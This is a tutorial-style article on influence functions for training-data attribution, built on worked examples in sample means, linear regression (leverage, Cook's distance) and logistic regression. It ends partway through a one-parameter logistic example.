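# Influence functions in low-dimensional models, and what they show about larger ones

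## What is an influence score, and why compute it in a small model?

Influence functions estimate how a fitted model would change if one example were removed from its training data. The calculation uses the first and second derivatives of the loss at the fitted model, so it requires no refitting. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s to study how much an estimate depends on single observations. Machine learning researchers now use it to trace predictions back to training data and to approximate cross-validation, which otherwise requires fitting the model many times.

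Influence scores are meant to show which training examples made a model give a particular answer. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) tested them on a case where they already knew which examples were responsible. They took the hospital records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, each with 127 features, and fitted a logistic regression (a model that turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability) to predict whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so that three of the remaining four were readmissions, and the model then misclassified many children in the test data. Influence scores exposed the problem. For a randomly chosen misclassified child, the four children in the training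 set were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patients. The model's coefficients did not expose it, since 14 features had larger coefficients than the one marking a patient as a child.

A training point is one example in the training set, made up of an input and its target (a patient's record, and whether the patient returned). The query is the input on which we want to explain the model's behaviour, here the misclassified child. The loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ fits training point $i$. Fitting the model means finding the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimize the sum of these losses. The gradient of a loss is the vector of its first derivatives, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the summed loss at $\hat\theta$. It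 measures curvature, or how sharply the summed loss climbs as the parameters move away from their fitted values.

A loss is strongly convex if it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere. Such a loss has one minimum and an invertible Hessian.

The removal effect of a training point is the exact change in the model when we drop that point and refit. We can measure this change in the parameters or in a behaviour, such as the model's prediction or loss on the query. The influence score estimates the removal effect without refitting the model.

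### Deriving the score

Dropping a point is all-or-nothing, so there is no derivative to take. In *The Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Jaeckel (1972) solved this by giving each observation a weight, where a weight of zero omits the observation. He lowered the weight slightly and studied the limit as the reduction went to zero.

Put a weight $w$ on point $i$ and leave every other point at weight 1:

$$L_w(\theta)=\sum_{j\neq i}\ell_j(\theta)+w\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

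Let $\theta(w)$ be the minimiser of this loss. Then $\theta(1)$ is the ordinary fit $\hat\theta$, and $\theta(0)$ is the fit without point $i$. The removal effect on the parameters is $\theta(0)-\theta(1)$.

At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\nabla\ell_j(\theta(w))+w\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta(w))=0.$$

This holds for every $w$, so the derivative of the left side with respect to $w$ is zero as well. The weight enters the equation twice, once as the multiplier in front of point $i$'s gradient and once through $\theta(w)$, which shifts as the weight changes. The product and chain rules therefore give

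$$\nabla\ell_i(\theta(w))+H_w\,\frac{d\theta}{dw}=0,$$

where $H_w$ is the Hessian of the weighted loss at $\theta(w)$. At $w=1$ this Hessian is simply $H$. Writing $g_i$ for the gradient of point $i$'s loss at $\hat\theta$, we get $d\theta/dw=-H^{-1}g_i$.

Everything so far is exact. The approximation comes in the last step, which follows the tangent at $w=1$ in a straight line all the way to $w=0$. The weight changes by $-1$, so

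$$\theta(0)-\theta(1)\approx H^{-1}g_i.$$

For a measured behaviour $f(\theta)$, one more use of the chain rule turns the estimated shift in the parameters into an estimated shift in $f$:

$$f(\theta(0))-f(\theta(1))\approx\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The right-hand side is the influence score. A positive score means that removing the training point raises the measured quantity. If that quantity is the loss on the query, points with positive scores are helpful, because the model would do worse without them. In the hospital data, the one child who had not returned scored strongly positive, and the three who had returned scored strongly negative.

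Papers differ in the sign and scale they give influence scores. Koh and Liang average the loss over the $n$ training points instead of summing it, and they define influence as the effect of adding weight to a point. Multiplying their quantity by $-1/n$ gives the score above, because the minus sign turns adding into removing and the $1/n$ cancels a factor of $n$ that averaging puts into the inverse Hessian. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2026) uses the summed loss and the same sign as here.

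At $\hat\theta$ the gradients of all the training points add up to zero. Removing point $i$ leaves a net gradient of $-g_i$, so the parameters are no longer at the minimum of the loss. The inverse Hessian converts that gradient into a distance to the new minimum, which is close by where the loss is sharply curved and further off where it is shallow. Koh and Liang describe this effect as the resistance of the other training points, and they checked how much it matters on a logistic regression that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the inverse Hessian, every training image with the query's label was scored as helpful and every image with the other label as harmful, when in fact many images with the query's own label were harmful.

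The derivation assumed a loss with two derivatives, parameters at the minimum, and an invertible Hessian. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) obtain the same derivative for arbitrary changes of weight, using the implicit function theorem, which guarantees that $\theta(w)$ exists and varies smoothly near $w=1$. Their error bounds require the Hessian to stay safely invertible over the whole range of parameters, which for a minimisation problem amounts to strong convexity across that range. Rubinstein and Hopkins regard this as unrealistic even for many convex problems, and they replace it with conditions on a small neighbourhood of the estimated refit. Strong convexity guarantees that the path from $w=1$ to $w=0$ has a tangent, but neither it nor the other assumptions keep the path from bending away from that tangent.

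### The sample mean

The smallest useful model has a single parameter and no inputs. Give each observation $x_i$ the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-x_i)^2$. The value that minimises the sum is the sample mean $m$. The gradient of point $i$'s loss at the mean is $m-x_i$, and each of the $n$ points contributes exactly 1 to the second derivative, so $H=n$. The influence score is therefore

$$\frac{m-x_i}{n}.$$

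The exact removal effect takes one line of arithmetic. Without $x_i$ the observations sum to $nm-x_i$, and their mean is that sum divided by $n-1$. Subtracting $m$ leaves

$$\frac{m-x_i}{n-1}.$$

So the score has the right sign and ranks the points correctly, but it is too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$. With a thousand observations, the error is only 0.1%.

With five observations the gap is easy to see. Take the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, whose mean is 4. Removing the 10 brings the mean down to 2.5, a change of $-1.5$. The score is $(4-10)/5=-1.2$, an underestimate by a fifth. If the 10 carries weight $w$, the mean is $(10+10w)/(4+w)$, and the slope of this curve rises from 1.2 at $w=1$ to 1.875 at $w=0$. Jaeckel's derivative of the weighted mean explains why: it is the distance from the observation to the current mean, divided by the total weight. As the 10 loses weight, the mean retreats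 from it and the total weight falls, so each further reduction moves the mean by more than the last. The score uses the starting slope throughout. (A Newton step, which uses the Hessian without the removed point, has $n-1$ in the denominator and is exact here.)

The error of the score in this model is $(m-x_i)/(n(n-1))$. For an observation at a fixed distance from the mean, the error shrinks like $1/n^2$, while the removal effect shrinks only like $1/n$. More generally, for the removal of any fixed number of points, Giordano and colleagues bound the error by a constant times the square of the largest gradient, divided by $n^2$. But the largest gradient can grow as data accumulate. Their paper gives the example of the squared loss used here with normally distributed data, where the most extreme observation keeps growing with $n$ even though the average squared gradient stabilizes. If one assumes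 only that this average stays bounded, their bound weakens to a constant divided by $n$. A typical point's removal effect is also of order $1/n$, so the weaker bound alone does not show that the error is small compared with the effect.

A second source of error is unrelated to the parameters. Suppose the measured behaviour is the loss on a query whose target is 3. This loss is 0.5 when the mean is 4 and 0.125 after the 10 is removed, a fall of 0.375. The gradient of the query's loss at 4 is 1, so the score is $1\times(-1.2)=-1.2$. A change of that size would leave a squared loss of $-0.7$, which is impossible. Most of the discrepancy comes from approximating a curved loss with a straight line. Putting the estimated new mean, 2.8, directly into the loss gives an estimated fall of 0.48, which is much closer to the true 0.375. This second error would not arise if the measured behaviour were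 the prediction itself, since the prediction in this model is just $\theta$.

### What a small model offers

The method was first developed on models not much larger than this one. Jaeckel's paper, an internal memorandum at Bell Laboratories, used the derivative to estimate the variance and bias of statistical estimates. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, treated the estimate as a function of the whole distribution of the data and used essentially the same derivative to analyse robustness. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, deleted points from linear regressions and compared the fits before and after. He used matrix algebra to compute the exact result from the full fit, which avoided running $n+1$ separate regressions. Koh and Liang brought the method to modern machine learning, with approximations that avoid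 inverting the Hessian explicitly. They note that most of the earlier work used small datasets (24 points and 10 parameters in one 1980 study) and could therefore focus on exact solutions or on characterising the error.

The main reason to work with small models is still that their influence scores can be computed without further approximation. Forming and inverting the Hessian of a model with $p$ parameters and $n$ training examples takes on the order of $np^2+p^3$ operations, which is trivial for two parameters and infeasible for millions. Influence scores already approximate the effect of retraining, and in a large network the scores themselves have to be approximated. When they then disagree with retraining, it is hard to tell why. Koh and Liang compared the two on a small convolutional network and found a correlation of 0.86, but training had not converged, and they had to add damping,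 a positive constant on the diagonal of the Hessian, to make the inverse usable. The correlation could have fallen short of 1 because of the incomplete training, the damping, the way they retrained, or the straight-line extrapolation itself.

A model with a few parameters and a strongly convex loss rules out these alternatives. One can compute and invert the Hessian exactly. The loss has a single optimum, so "the model without this point" refers to one definite model. Refitting takes a fraction of a second, so one can find the true effect of removing each point in the dataset and compare it with the score. Any remaining gap comes from the first-order estimate. Having many more points than parameters also helps, because removing one point then usually changes the fit only slightly, and the estimate is designed for small changes. Rubinstein and Hopkins similarly work out error rates for logistic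 regression on normally distributed inputs, which they call "a deliberately simple toy model", to put numbers on quantities that general theorems leave abstract.

If the score fails in a small model that satisfies every assumption, the estimate itself is at fault, and there is no obvious reason a larger model would avoid the problem. Success in the same small model is weaker evidence about a large network, which may violate the assumptions that made the success possible.

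Small models also make it easier to separate two questions that are often confused in practice: whether the score is close to the removal effect, and whether the removal effect is what one wanted to know. In the earlier example, one could ask which of the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 made the mean equal to 4. For the observation with the value 4, the removal effect and the score are both zero, so the estimate is perfect. Yet that observation supplied 4 of the 20 units in the sum, and someone dividing up the total would give it some share. A better calculation can't settle which answer is right. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) surveys methods based on several definitions of influence, some for single points and others for groups, and describes some of the perspectives as orthogonal to one another.

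The hospital example has the same gap. The scores correctly identified four children whose records dominated the prediction, but the model went wrong because 20 other children were missing from the data. Even an accurate influence score only covers the effect of removing points that are in the data.

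## What makes a point influential in linear regression?

Linear regression predicts a target as a weighted sum of inputs, using the weights that minimise the sum of squared errors. A training point's influence score and the exact effect of removing it both have short formulas, so we can compare them for every point without refitting the model.

Take five training points, each with one input $x$ and a target $y$:

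$$(-3,-3),\quad(-2,-2),\quad(-1,-1),\quad(0,0),\quad(6,0).$$

The first four lie exactly on the line $y=x$. The fifth lies far to their right and well below that line. Fitting a slope and an intercept to all five gives

$$\hat y=-1.2+0.28\,x.$$

Without the fifth point, the slope would be 1, so this point lowers it by 0.72. A good influence score should clearly show that effect.

### The score is a product of two terms

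Write $\mathbf{x}_i$ for the input vector of point $i$, with a 1 in front for the intercept. The fifth point, for example, has $\mathbf{x}_5=(1,6)$. The residual $e_i$ is the observed target minus the fitted value. If each point's loss is half its squared error, the gradient of that loss is $-\mathbf{x}_ie_i$. The Hessian is $H=\sum_j\mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^\top$, and the influence score on the parameters is

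$$H^{-1}g_i=-H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i\;e_i.$$

*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (Huang, Burt and colleagues, 2024) calls the two factors the leverage-like term and the residual term. The leverage-like term depends only on the inputs, so the targets affect a point's influence only through the residual.

For the slope of a line with one input, the score simplifies to

$$-\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2}\;e_i,$$

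where $\bar x$ is the mean input. In the example $\bar x=0$ and the sum of squares is 50, so the score is just $-x_ie_i/50$. The fifth point has a fitted value of 0.48 and a target of 0. Its residual is $-0.48$ and its score is $6\times0.48/50=0.0576$.

That has the right sign, since removing the point does raise the slope. But 0.0576 is less than a tenth of the true change.

### The exact removal effect

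The missing ingredient is the point's leverage. In least squares, each fitted value is a weighted sum of all the targets. The leverage $h_i$ is the weight that a point's own target has in its own fitted value:

$$h_i=\mathbf{x}_i^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i.$$

If we raised the target of point $i$ by 1 and refitted, the line would rise by $h_i$ at that point. With one input and an intercept,

$$h_i=\frac1n+\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2}.$$

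Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and does not depend on the targets. It is smallest at the mean input and grows with distance from it. The fifth point has leverage $1/5+36/50=0.92$, so changing that point's target by 1 moves the line at $x=6$ by 0.92. With several inputs, a point far from the mean along a direction in which the inputs barely vary has more leverage than one equally far out along a direction in which they vary a lot.

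To find the removal effect, consider the equations that the refitted parameters $\hat\theta_{-i}$ must satisfy. Removing point $i$ takes $\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top$ out of the Hessian, so

$$(H-\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top)\,\hat\theta_{-i}=\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{x}_jy_j.$$

If we put the old parameters $\hat\theta$ into the left side, the result is too large by $\mathbf{x}_ie_i$. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

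$$(H-\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top)(\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta)=-\mathbf{x}_ie_i.$$

Solving this means inverting the Hessian without point $i$, which is exactly what a Newton step does. The step is exact in linear regression because the loss is quadratic. And there is no need to invert a new matrix for every point, because a standard identity for rank-one updates expresses the new inverse in terms of the old one:

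$$(H-\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top)^{-1}=H^{-1}+\frac{H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top H^{-1}}{1-h_i}.$$

Multiply both sides by $\mathbf{x}_i$. The right side becomes $H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i$ times $1+h_i/(1-h_i)$, which equals $1/(1-h_i)$. Therefore

$$\hat\theta_{-i}-\hat\theta=\frac{-H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i\,e_i}{1-h_i}=\frac{\text{influence score}}{1-h_i}.$$

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu et al., 2024) traces this formula to Beckman and Trussell (1974) and to Cook. The formula holds for the parameters and for anything linear in them, such as a prediction. The sample mean is the special case with an intercept and no inputs, where every point has leverage $1/n$. This is why the mean's scores were too small by a factor of $(n-1)/n$.

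For the five points, the formula gives:

| Training point | Residual | Leverage | Score for the slope | Removal effect on the slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−3, −3) | −0.96 | 0.38 | −0.0576 | −0.093 |
| (−2, −2) | −0.24 | 0.28 | −0.0096 | −0.013 |
| (−1, −1) | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.0096 | 0.012 |
| (0, 0) | 1.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| (6, 0) | −0.48 | 0.92 | 0.0576 | 0.72 |

The score of the fifth point, divided by 0.08, gives exactly the 0.72 that we get by refitting.

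### Large errors and large effects

The point $(0,0)$ has the largest residual, but removing it doesn't change the slope. It sits at the mean input, where changing a point's output shifts the whole line up or down without tilting it. Removing the point does lower the intercept by 0.3. So a point's influence depends on the behaviour we measure, and a point with a large residual can have no influence on a particular behaviour.

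High leverage alone doesn't make a point influential either. If the fifth point were $(6,6)$, its leverage would still be 0.92, but it would lie on the line through the other four, so removing it wouldn't change the fitted line. Carnegie Mellon University's *Outliers and Influential Points* (2015), a set of lecture notes, includes a small simulation of both cases. The slope fitted to the main cloud of points is 1.96. Adding a point far outside the cloud but in line with it changes the slope only to 2.00. Adding a point whose input and target are each unremarkable but unusual in combination changes it to 1.69. Another set of notes from the university describes high-leverage points as only potentially influential, because they can have little effect on the fit.

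The residual in the table is also a poor guide to how unusual the fifth point is. The line through the other four points predicts a target of 6 at $x=6$, so it misses the actual target by 6. In the full fit the miss is only 0.48. The point has pulled the line towards itself and so removed most of the evidence against it. In general the two residuals obey

$$e_i=(1-h_i)\times(\text{residual from the fit without point }i).$$

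The point $(6,0)$ has leverage 0.92, so its ordinary residual is only 8% of its residual from the fit without it. For $(0,0)$, the residual from the fit without the point is 1.5, and the ordinary residual is 80% of that. An analyst who looked for the outlier by sorting the ordinary residuals by size would pick $(0,0)$, which lies exactly on the line through three of the other points, and would rank $(6,0)$ only joint third.

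This also explains why the influence score is so small for the fifth point. The score uses the residual from the full fit, which the point itself has already shrunk. Dividing by $1-h_i$ gives the residual the point would have if the model were fit without it.

### How much the score understates

Rearranging the exact formula shows that the score falls short of the removal effect by a fraction equal to the leverage, which is 92% for $(6,0)$ and 38% for $(-3,-3)$. Leverage is positive in any model with an intercept, so the score understates the size of every non-zero effect that removing a single point has on a parameter or prediction. This shortfall is largest for high-leverage points, which are most able to change the fit.

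We can watch the extrapolation fail by removing the fifth point gradually. If we take away a fraction $u$ of a point's weight, the same algebra gives a parameter change of

$$\frac{u}{1-u\,h_i}\times\text{influence score}.$$

Removing half the weight of the fifth point raises the slope by 0.053, and removing 90% raises it by 0.30. Removing the last 10% raises it by another 0.42, more than the first 90% did. Even a small remaining weight at $x=6$ strongly affects the line, because no other point is nearby. The influence score measures how fast the slope changes when we start removing weight, and at that stage it barely changes.

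When a point has high leverage, adding higher-order derivatives improves the estimate of its removal effect slowly. The factor $1/(1-h_i)$ equals $1+h_i+h_i^2+\cdots$, and Hu and colleagues prove that each extra term corresponds to one more order in the Taylor expansion around the full fit. The first two terms recover 86% of the removal effect for $(-3,-3)$, but ten terms recover only 57% for $(6,0)$.

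The same problem appears in real data at a moderate leverage. Huang and colleagues took a random tenth of a dataset of 1,295 saltmarsh sparrows and fitted a regression with head, wing and beak length among its variables. The coefficient for head length was $-0.69$, but removing one bird changed it to 0.399. That bird may have been another species, or its record may have contained a typing mistake or been correct. The influence score identified the right bird but predicted that removing it would change the coefficient only to $-0.401$, so an analyst who relied on the prediction would have wrongly concluded that removing one bird could not change the sign. The true change was 1.09 and the estimated change was 0.29, which by the exact formula implies a leverage of about 0.73.

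### Why the scores sum to zero

The scores in the table add up to zero. This holds for any fit at a minimum, because the gradients of all the training points add up to zero there and the score multiplies each gradient by the same matrix. The removal effects don't have to add up to zero, and in the example they add up to 0.63.

A large score for one point therefore requires opposing scores elsewhere. The scores of $(6,0)$ and $(-3,-3)$ are equal in size and opposite in sign, but removing the first point changes the slope almost eight times as much as removing the second. Someone looking only at the size of the scores would consider the two points equally important.

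Summary statistics can hide this error. Across the five points, the scores and removal effects have a correlation of 0.85 and rank the points in the same order from most negative to most positive, yet the estimate for the one point that matters is too small by a factor of 12.5. Hu and colleagues also warn that scores that correlate well with removal effects overall can still be misleading for extreme points.

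### Cook's distance

So far the measured behaviour has been the slope. Cook wanted a single number for how much a point affects the whole fit. His measure, now known as Cook's distance, takes the change in every fitted value when we remove point $i$, squares the changes and adds them up:

$$D_i=\frac{1}{p\,s^2}\sum_j\left(\hat y_j-\hat y_j^{(-i)}\right)^2=\frac{e_i^2}{p\,s^2}\cdot\frac{h_i}{(1-h_i)^2}.$$

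Here $\hat y_j^{(-i)}$ is the fitted value at point $j$ when the model is fitted without point $i$, $p$ is the number of parameters, and $s^2$ is the estimated error variance (the sum of squared residuals divided by $n-p$). The second expression follows from the exact removal formula and can be computed from the full fit alone.

In the example, $s^2=0.96$. The fifth point has the largest Cook's distance, 17.25, followed by $(-3,-3)$ with 0.47 and $(0,0)$ with 0.23. The other two are below 0.05. Removing $(0,0)$ doesn't change the slope, but it lowers every fitted value by 0.3, so the point ranks third in influence on the fit as a whole.

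Cook judged the size of this number by comparing it with the confidence region for the parameters, which is the set of parameter values that are plausible given the data at a chosen confidence level. He suggested that in an uncomplicated analysis, the estimate should stay within the 10% region when any single point is removed. Removing $(6,0)$ moves it to the edge of the 98% region. The standard is hard to meet with only five points, and even removing $(0,0)$ moves the estimate to the edge of the 20% region.

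Cook's distance also separates two ways of being influential. Dividing a residual by its estimated standard error, $s\sqrt{1-h_i}$, gives the studentized residual $t_i$, which corrects for the fact that high-leverage points tend to have small residuals. In the example, this correction is enough to put $(6,0)$ first, at $-1.73$ against 1.37 for $(0,0)$. In terms of $t_i$,

$$D_i=\frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

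The first factor measures how badly the point fits, and the second how strongly its position lets it affect the line. Cook illustrated the trade-off with four imaginary points that have the same Cook's distance. Their studentized residuals are 1, 1.7, 3 and 5.2, and their leverages are 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, respectively. Only the two with the larger residuals could be rejected as having an outlying target. To understand why the other two matter, one would have to look at their inputs.

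Cook's main real example was a dataset compiled by Longley, which relates American employment from 1947 to 1962 to six economic variables. The largest studentized residual is for 1956 and the highest leverage is for 1962, but 1951 has the largest Cook's distance. It combines the third-largest studentized residual with a leverage of about 0.62. Cook noted that 1951 was the first full year of the Korean War. With 16 observations and seven parameters, influence scores would understate the effect of removing 1951 by 62% and the effect of removing 1962 by 69%.

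Cook's distance has no sign and isn't tied to a query, so it doesn't show whether a training point raised or lowered a particular prediction. It does give an upper bound on the size of such effects. Cook showed that removing a point changes the prediction at its own input at least as much as any other prediction, relative to each prediction's standard error.

If we treat Cook's distance as the measured behaviour and compute influence scores for it, every training point gets a score of zero, so the scores are not useful. The distance is zero at the full fit and grows with the square of the parameter change, so its gradient at the full fit is zero. Hu and colleagues point out that the same happens for the squared change in the parameters and for the loss on the training set.

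Cook's measure of influence was one of many. Chatterjee and Hadi (1986), in *Influential Observations, High Leverage Points, and Outliers in Linear Regression*, complained of a "bewilderingly large number" of them and concluded that three, together with some plots, were enough.

### When the top-scored point is the wrong one

The scores understate every effect, which would be a minor defect if they still identified the most influential point. They do in the table, at least among the points whose removal raises the slope, but not if the outlier is further away.

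If the fifth point moves from $(6,0)$ to $(60,0)$, the slope of the full fit falls to 0.026. Removing the point still brings the slope back to 1, so its removal effect is 0.974. Its leverage rises to 0.9987, but its residual shrinks to $-0.08$ and its score is 0.0013, the smallest of the five. The point $(0,0)$ scores 0.0053, four times as much, although removing it would change the slope by only 0.007. The correlation between scores and removal effects drops from 0.85 to 0.17.

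The outlier's residual has shrunk almost to zero, and the outlier has moved the mean input from 0 to 10.8. The four ordinary points are all far from this new mean, so their residuals affect the slope. This is why $(0,0)$, whose score was zero before, now outranks the outlier.

Lowering the fifth point's target while keeping its input at 6 has a very different effect. The leverage stays the same, and both the score and the removal effect grow in proportion to the discrepancy. Hammoudeh and Lowd give this as the reason least squares is not robust, since a single bad target can move the parameters arbitrarily far. The score responds to this kind of outlier, though it underestimates the removal effect. An extreme input, however, can make the score drop sharply while the point still controls the fit.

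Huang and colleagues found the same failure with many more data points. They generated 1,000 points scattered around a line with slope $-1$ and added one point at $(10^6,10^6)$. The fitted slope was almost exactly 1, and removing the added point returned it to about $-1$. When they used influence scores to choose the one point whose removal would lower the slope most, they got one of the 1,000 ordinary points, and refitting without it left the slope at 0.999. They also proved more generally that as a single point moves away from the origin in a fixed direction, with its target growing in proportion, its score tends to zero, while the scores of other points need not.

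The scores did pick the right point when Huang and colleagues fitted the same data without an intercept. The sum-to-zero rule helps explain this. Without an intercept, the ordinary points' scores mostly have the same sign, so the outlier's score must be large enough to balance nearly all of them. With an intercept, many of the ordinary scores cancel each other, leaving little for the outlier to balance.

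These examples use extreme inputs, but Hu and colleagues prove that a wrong choice can happen under much milder conditions. In their setting, all training points except two, A and B, lie exactly on a plane. A and B are on the same side of the plane, and B is $p$ times as far from it as A. The measured behaviour is the prediction at the weighted average of their inputs, with weights 1 for A and $p$ for B. They choose this query because every other training point then has a zero or negative score, so only A or B can rank first.

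Their Theorem 3.1 states that if A has higher leverage than B, there is always some $p$ for which B has the higher score but removing A raises the prediction more. Changing $p$ varies the ratio of B's score to A's continuously, from near zero to arbitrarily large values. Multiplying this ratio by $(1-h_A)/(1-h_B)$, which is less than 1, gives the ratio of their removal effects. So any $p$ that puts the ratio of the scores between 1 and $(1-h_B)/(1-h_A)$ works.

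If A has leverage 0.8, B has leverage 0.2, and neither point's target affects the fitted value at the other, then the ratio of B's score to A's is $p^2$. The ranking is therefore wrong for every $p$ between 1 and 2. At $p=1.5$, B's score is more than twice A's, but removing A moves the prediction 1.8 times as far as removing B does.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, using targets and a query constructed to produce them. Hu and colleagues note that the failure persists over a region of queries around the one they chose. But they do not estimate how often it would happen in ordinary data, and if the two leverages are nearly equal, only a very narrow range of $p$ produces a wrong ranking.

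### When scores are accurate in linear models

Hu and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to the common view in machine learning that influence scores are an accurate substitute for refitting in linear models. They attribute this view to several papers, including Koh and Liang's. The exact formula shows that a point's score falls short of the actual effect of refitting without it by a fraction equal to its leverage, so the scores are accurate for every training point when all the leverages are small.

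When all leverages are small, the point with the highest score also has close to the largest removal effect. Suppose that no leverage exceeds $h_{\max}$. A point's removal effect is its score divided by $1-h_i$, so it is at least the score and at most $1/(1-h_{\max})$ times the score. Since no other point has a higher score, the top-scored point's removal effect is at least $1-h_{\max}$ times the largest one. If every leverage is below 0.02, the effect of the point chosen by score is at most 2% smaller than the largest effect.

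This is common when there is a lot of data and few inputs. An example from Carnegie Mellon University relates economic mobility in several hundred American communities to the share of workers with short commutes. Every leverage is below 0.02, including those of three remote places in Alaska where almost everyone has a short commute, so influence scores would be within 2% of the removal effects for all the communities. Leverage still matters here for deciding which points to worry about. Two of the Alaskan places, Kotzebue and Bethel, are among the ten communities with the largest Cook's distances but not among the ten with the largest studentized residuals.

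A single point can have a leverage close to 1 even in a large dataset. The leverages add up to the number of parameters, so having many points per parameter guarantees only that the average is small. The added point in the simulation by Huang and colleagues was one of 1,001. They remark that a simple plot of the data would have exposed it, and recommend plotting leverages and residuals alongside any automatic check.

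The correction adds very little computing time in linear regression. On a simulated dataset with 75,000 points and 50 parameters, Huang and colleagues needed 0.03 seconds for a method that ranks points by influence score and 0.05 seconds for one that ranks them by the exact effect of removing each point alone.

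## What changes in logistic regression?

In logistic regression, the weighted sum of the inputs is the log-odds, or logit, of a positive label. The function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the logit into a probability. The target $y_i$ is 1 for a positive training point and 0 for a negative one. The loss on a point is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the point's label.

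Write $p_i$ for the fitted probability that point $i$ is positive. The residual is $e_i=y_i-p_i$ and the gradient of the loss is $-\mathbf{x}_ie_i$, just as in linear regression. The Hessian is different:

$$H=\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)\,\mathbf{x}_j\mathbf{x}_j^\top.$$

The Hessian now weights each point by $p_j(1-p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the model's predicted probability for that point. The weight is 1/4 when $p_j$ is 1/2 and almost zero when $p_j$ is close to 0 or 1. Because the weights depend on the parameters, the Hessian changes as the parameters move, unlike in linear regression. As a result, there is no exact formula for the removal effect in general, and the score has a second source of error besides leverage.

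### The score is a product of three terms

If the measured behaviour is the loss on a query $q$, the influence score is

$$e_q\;e_i\;\mathbf{x}_q^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i.$$

Koh and Liang use this decomposition to show how influence differs from plain similarity between inputs.

The training point's residual $e_i$ measures how wrong the model is on that point. If the model gives the point's actual label a probability of 0.99, the residual has size 0.01 and the score is close to zero. If someone had recorded the opposite label and the fit were the same, the residual would have size 0.99 and the score would be 99 times as large. Mislabelled points therefore tend to score highly. But the residual cannot exceed 1 in size, unlike in linear regression, where a bad target can be wrong by any amount.

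The query's residual $e_q$ measures how wrong the model is on the query. It is the same for every training point, so it scales all the scores for a query without changing their order of size. When the model is almost certain of the query's correct label, every score is close to zero. (Scores for the query's logit do not contain this factor.)

The last term, $\mathbf{x}_q^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i$, is the similarity of the two inputs after correction by the inverse Hessian. It can be negative even when the plain inner product is positive. Suppose a model has an intercept and one input, the weights $p_j(1-p_j)$ add up to 10, and the input has a weighted mean of 2 and a weighted variance of 0.5. The corrected similarity of the inputs 3 and 1 is

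$$\frac{1}{10}+\frac{(3-2)(1-2)}{10\times0.5}=-0.1,$$

while their plain inner product, counting the intercept, is $1+3=4$. A positive training point at 1 raises the log-odds there, which tilts the fitted line and lowers the log-odds at 3. That makes it harmful to a positive query at 3, even though the two have the same label.

This is how a training image could be harmful to a query with the same label in Koh and Liang's comparison of 1s and 7s. Plain similarity can't reproduce this because pixel values, and therefore the inner product of two images, are never negative. When Koh and Liang left out the training point's residual but kept the inverse Hessian, many images whose scores should have been close to zero appeared highly influential.

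### The Newton step and weighted leverage

Newton's method minimises a function by approximating it with a quadratic at the current parameters and jumping to the quadratic's minimum. It then repeats the process from there. A Newton step for the removal of point $i$ makes one such jump on the loss without that point, starting from the full fit. The gradient of the remaining loss is $-g_i$ there, and its Hessian is $H$ minus the removed point's own contribution. The estimated change in the parameters is therefore

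$$\left(H-p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i\mathbf{x}_i^\top\right)^{-1}g_i.$$

The contribution of a single point still has rank one, so the identity used for linear regression applies again and gives

$$\text{Newton step}=\frac{\text{influence score}}{1-h_i},\qquad h_i=p_i(1-p_i)\,\mathbf{x}_i^\top H^{-1}\mathbf{x}_i.$$

Here $h_i$ is the weighted leverage. It has the same meaning as in linear regression, but only for tiny changes. Moving a point's label slightly would move its fitted probability by $h_i$ times as much. Without a penalty, the weighted leverages still add up to the number of parameters.

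*Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) credits Pregibon with observing in 1981 that this step is remarkably accurate for removing single points from logistic regressions. Pregibon's example used only 39 tests of whether the rate and volume of air a person breathed in caused blood vessels in the fingers to constrict, according to SAS's *The LOGISTIC Procedure*.

The correction matters most for a point with an extreme input and a label that contradicts the other points. For example, a model with a slope and no intercept, fit to 20 points with input 1, of which 15 are positive, has a slope of $\log 3$, or about 1.10. Adding one negative point with input 20 lowers the slope to $-0.05$, and the model then gives the points at 1 a 49% chance of being positive, although 75% of them are. Removing the added point would raise the slope by 1.15, but its influence score is 0.064.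 The point's leverage is 0.94, and dividing the score by one minus the unrounded leverage gives a Newton step of 1.05, which is 91% of the actual change.

If the added point had been positive, its leverage would have been about three in a hundred million, because the model would already be almost certain of its label and its weight $p_i(1-p_i)$ would be tiny. In linear regression with the same inputs, the point would have a leverage of 0.95 whatever its target. An extreme input therefore matters much less in logistic regression when the model confidently predicts the right label.

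### When the curvature changes

The Newton step is exact in linear regression but only an estimate in logistic regression, because it uses the curvature at the old fit. A one-parameter model shows how large the error can be.

Suppose that $n$ training points all have the input 1, and $m$ of them are positive. The only parameter is the log-odds of a positive. The best fit gives every point a probability of $m/n$, so

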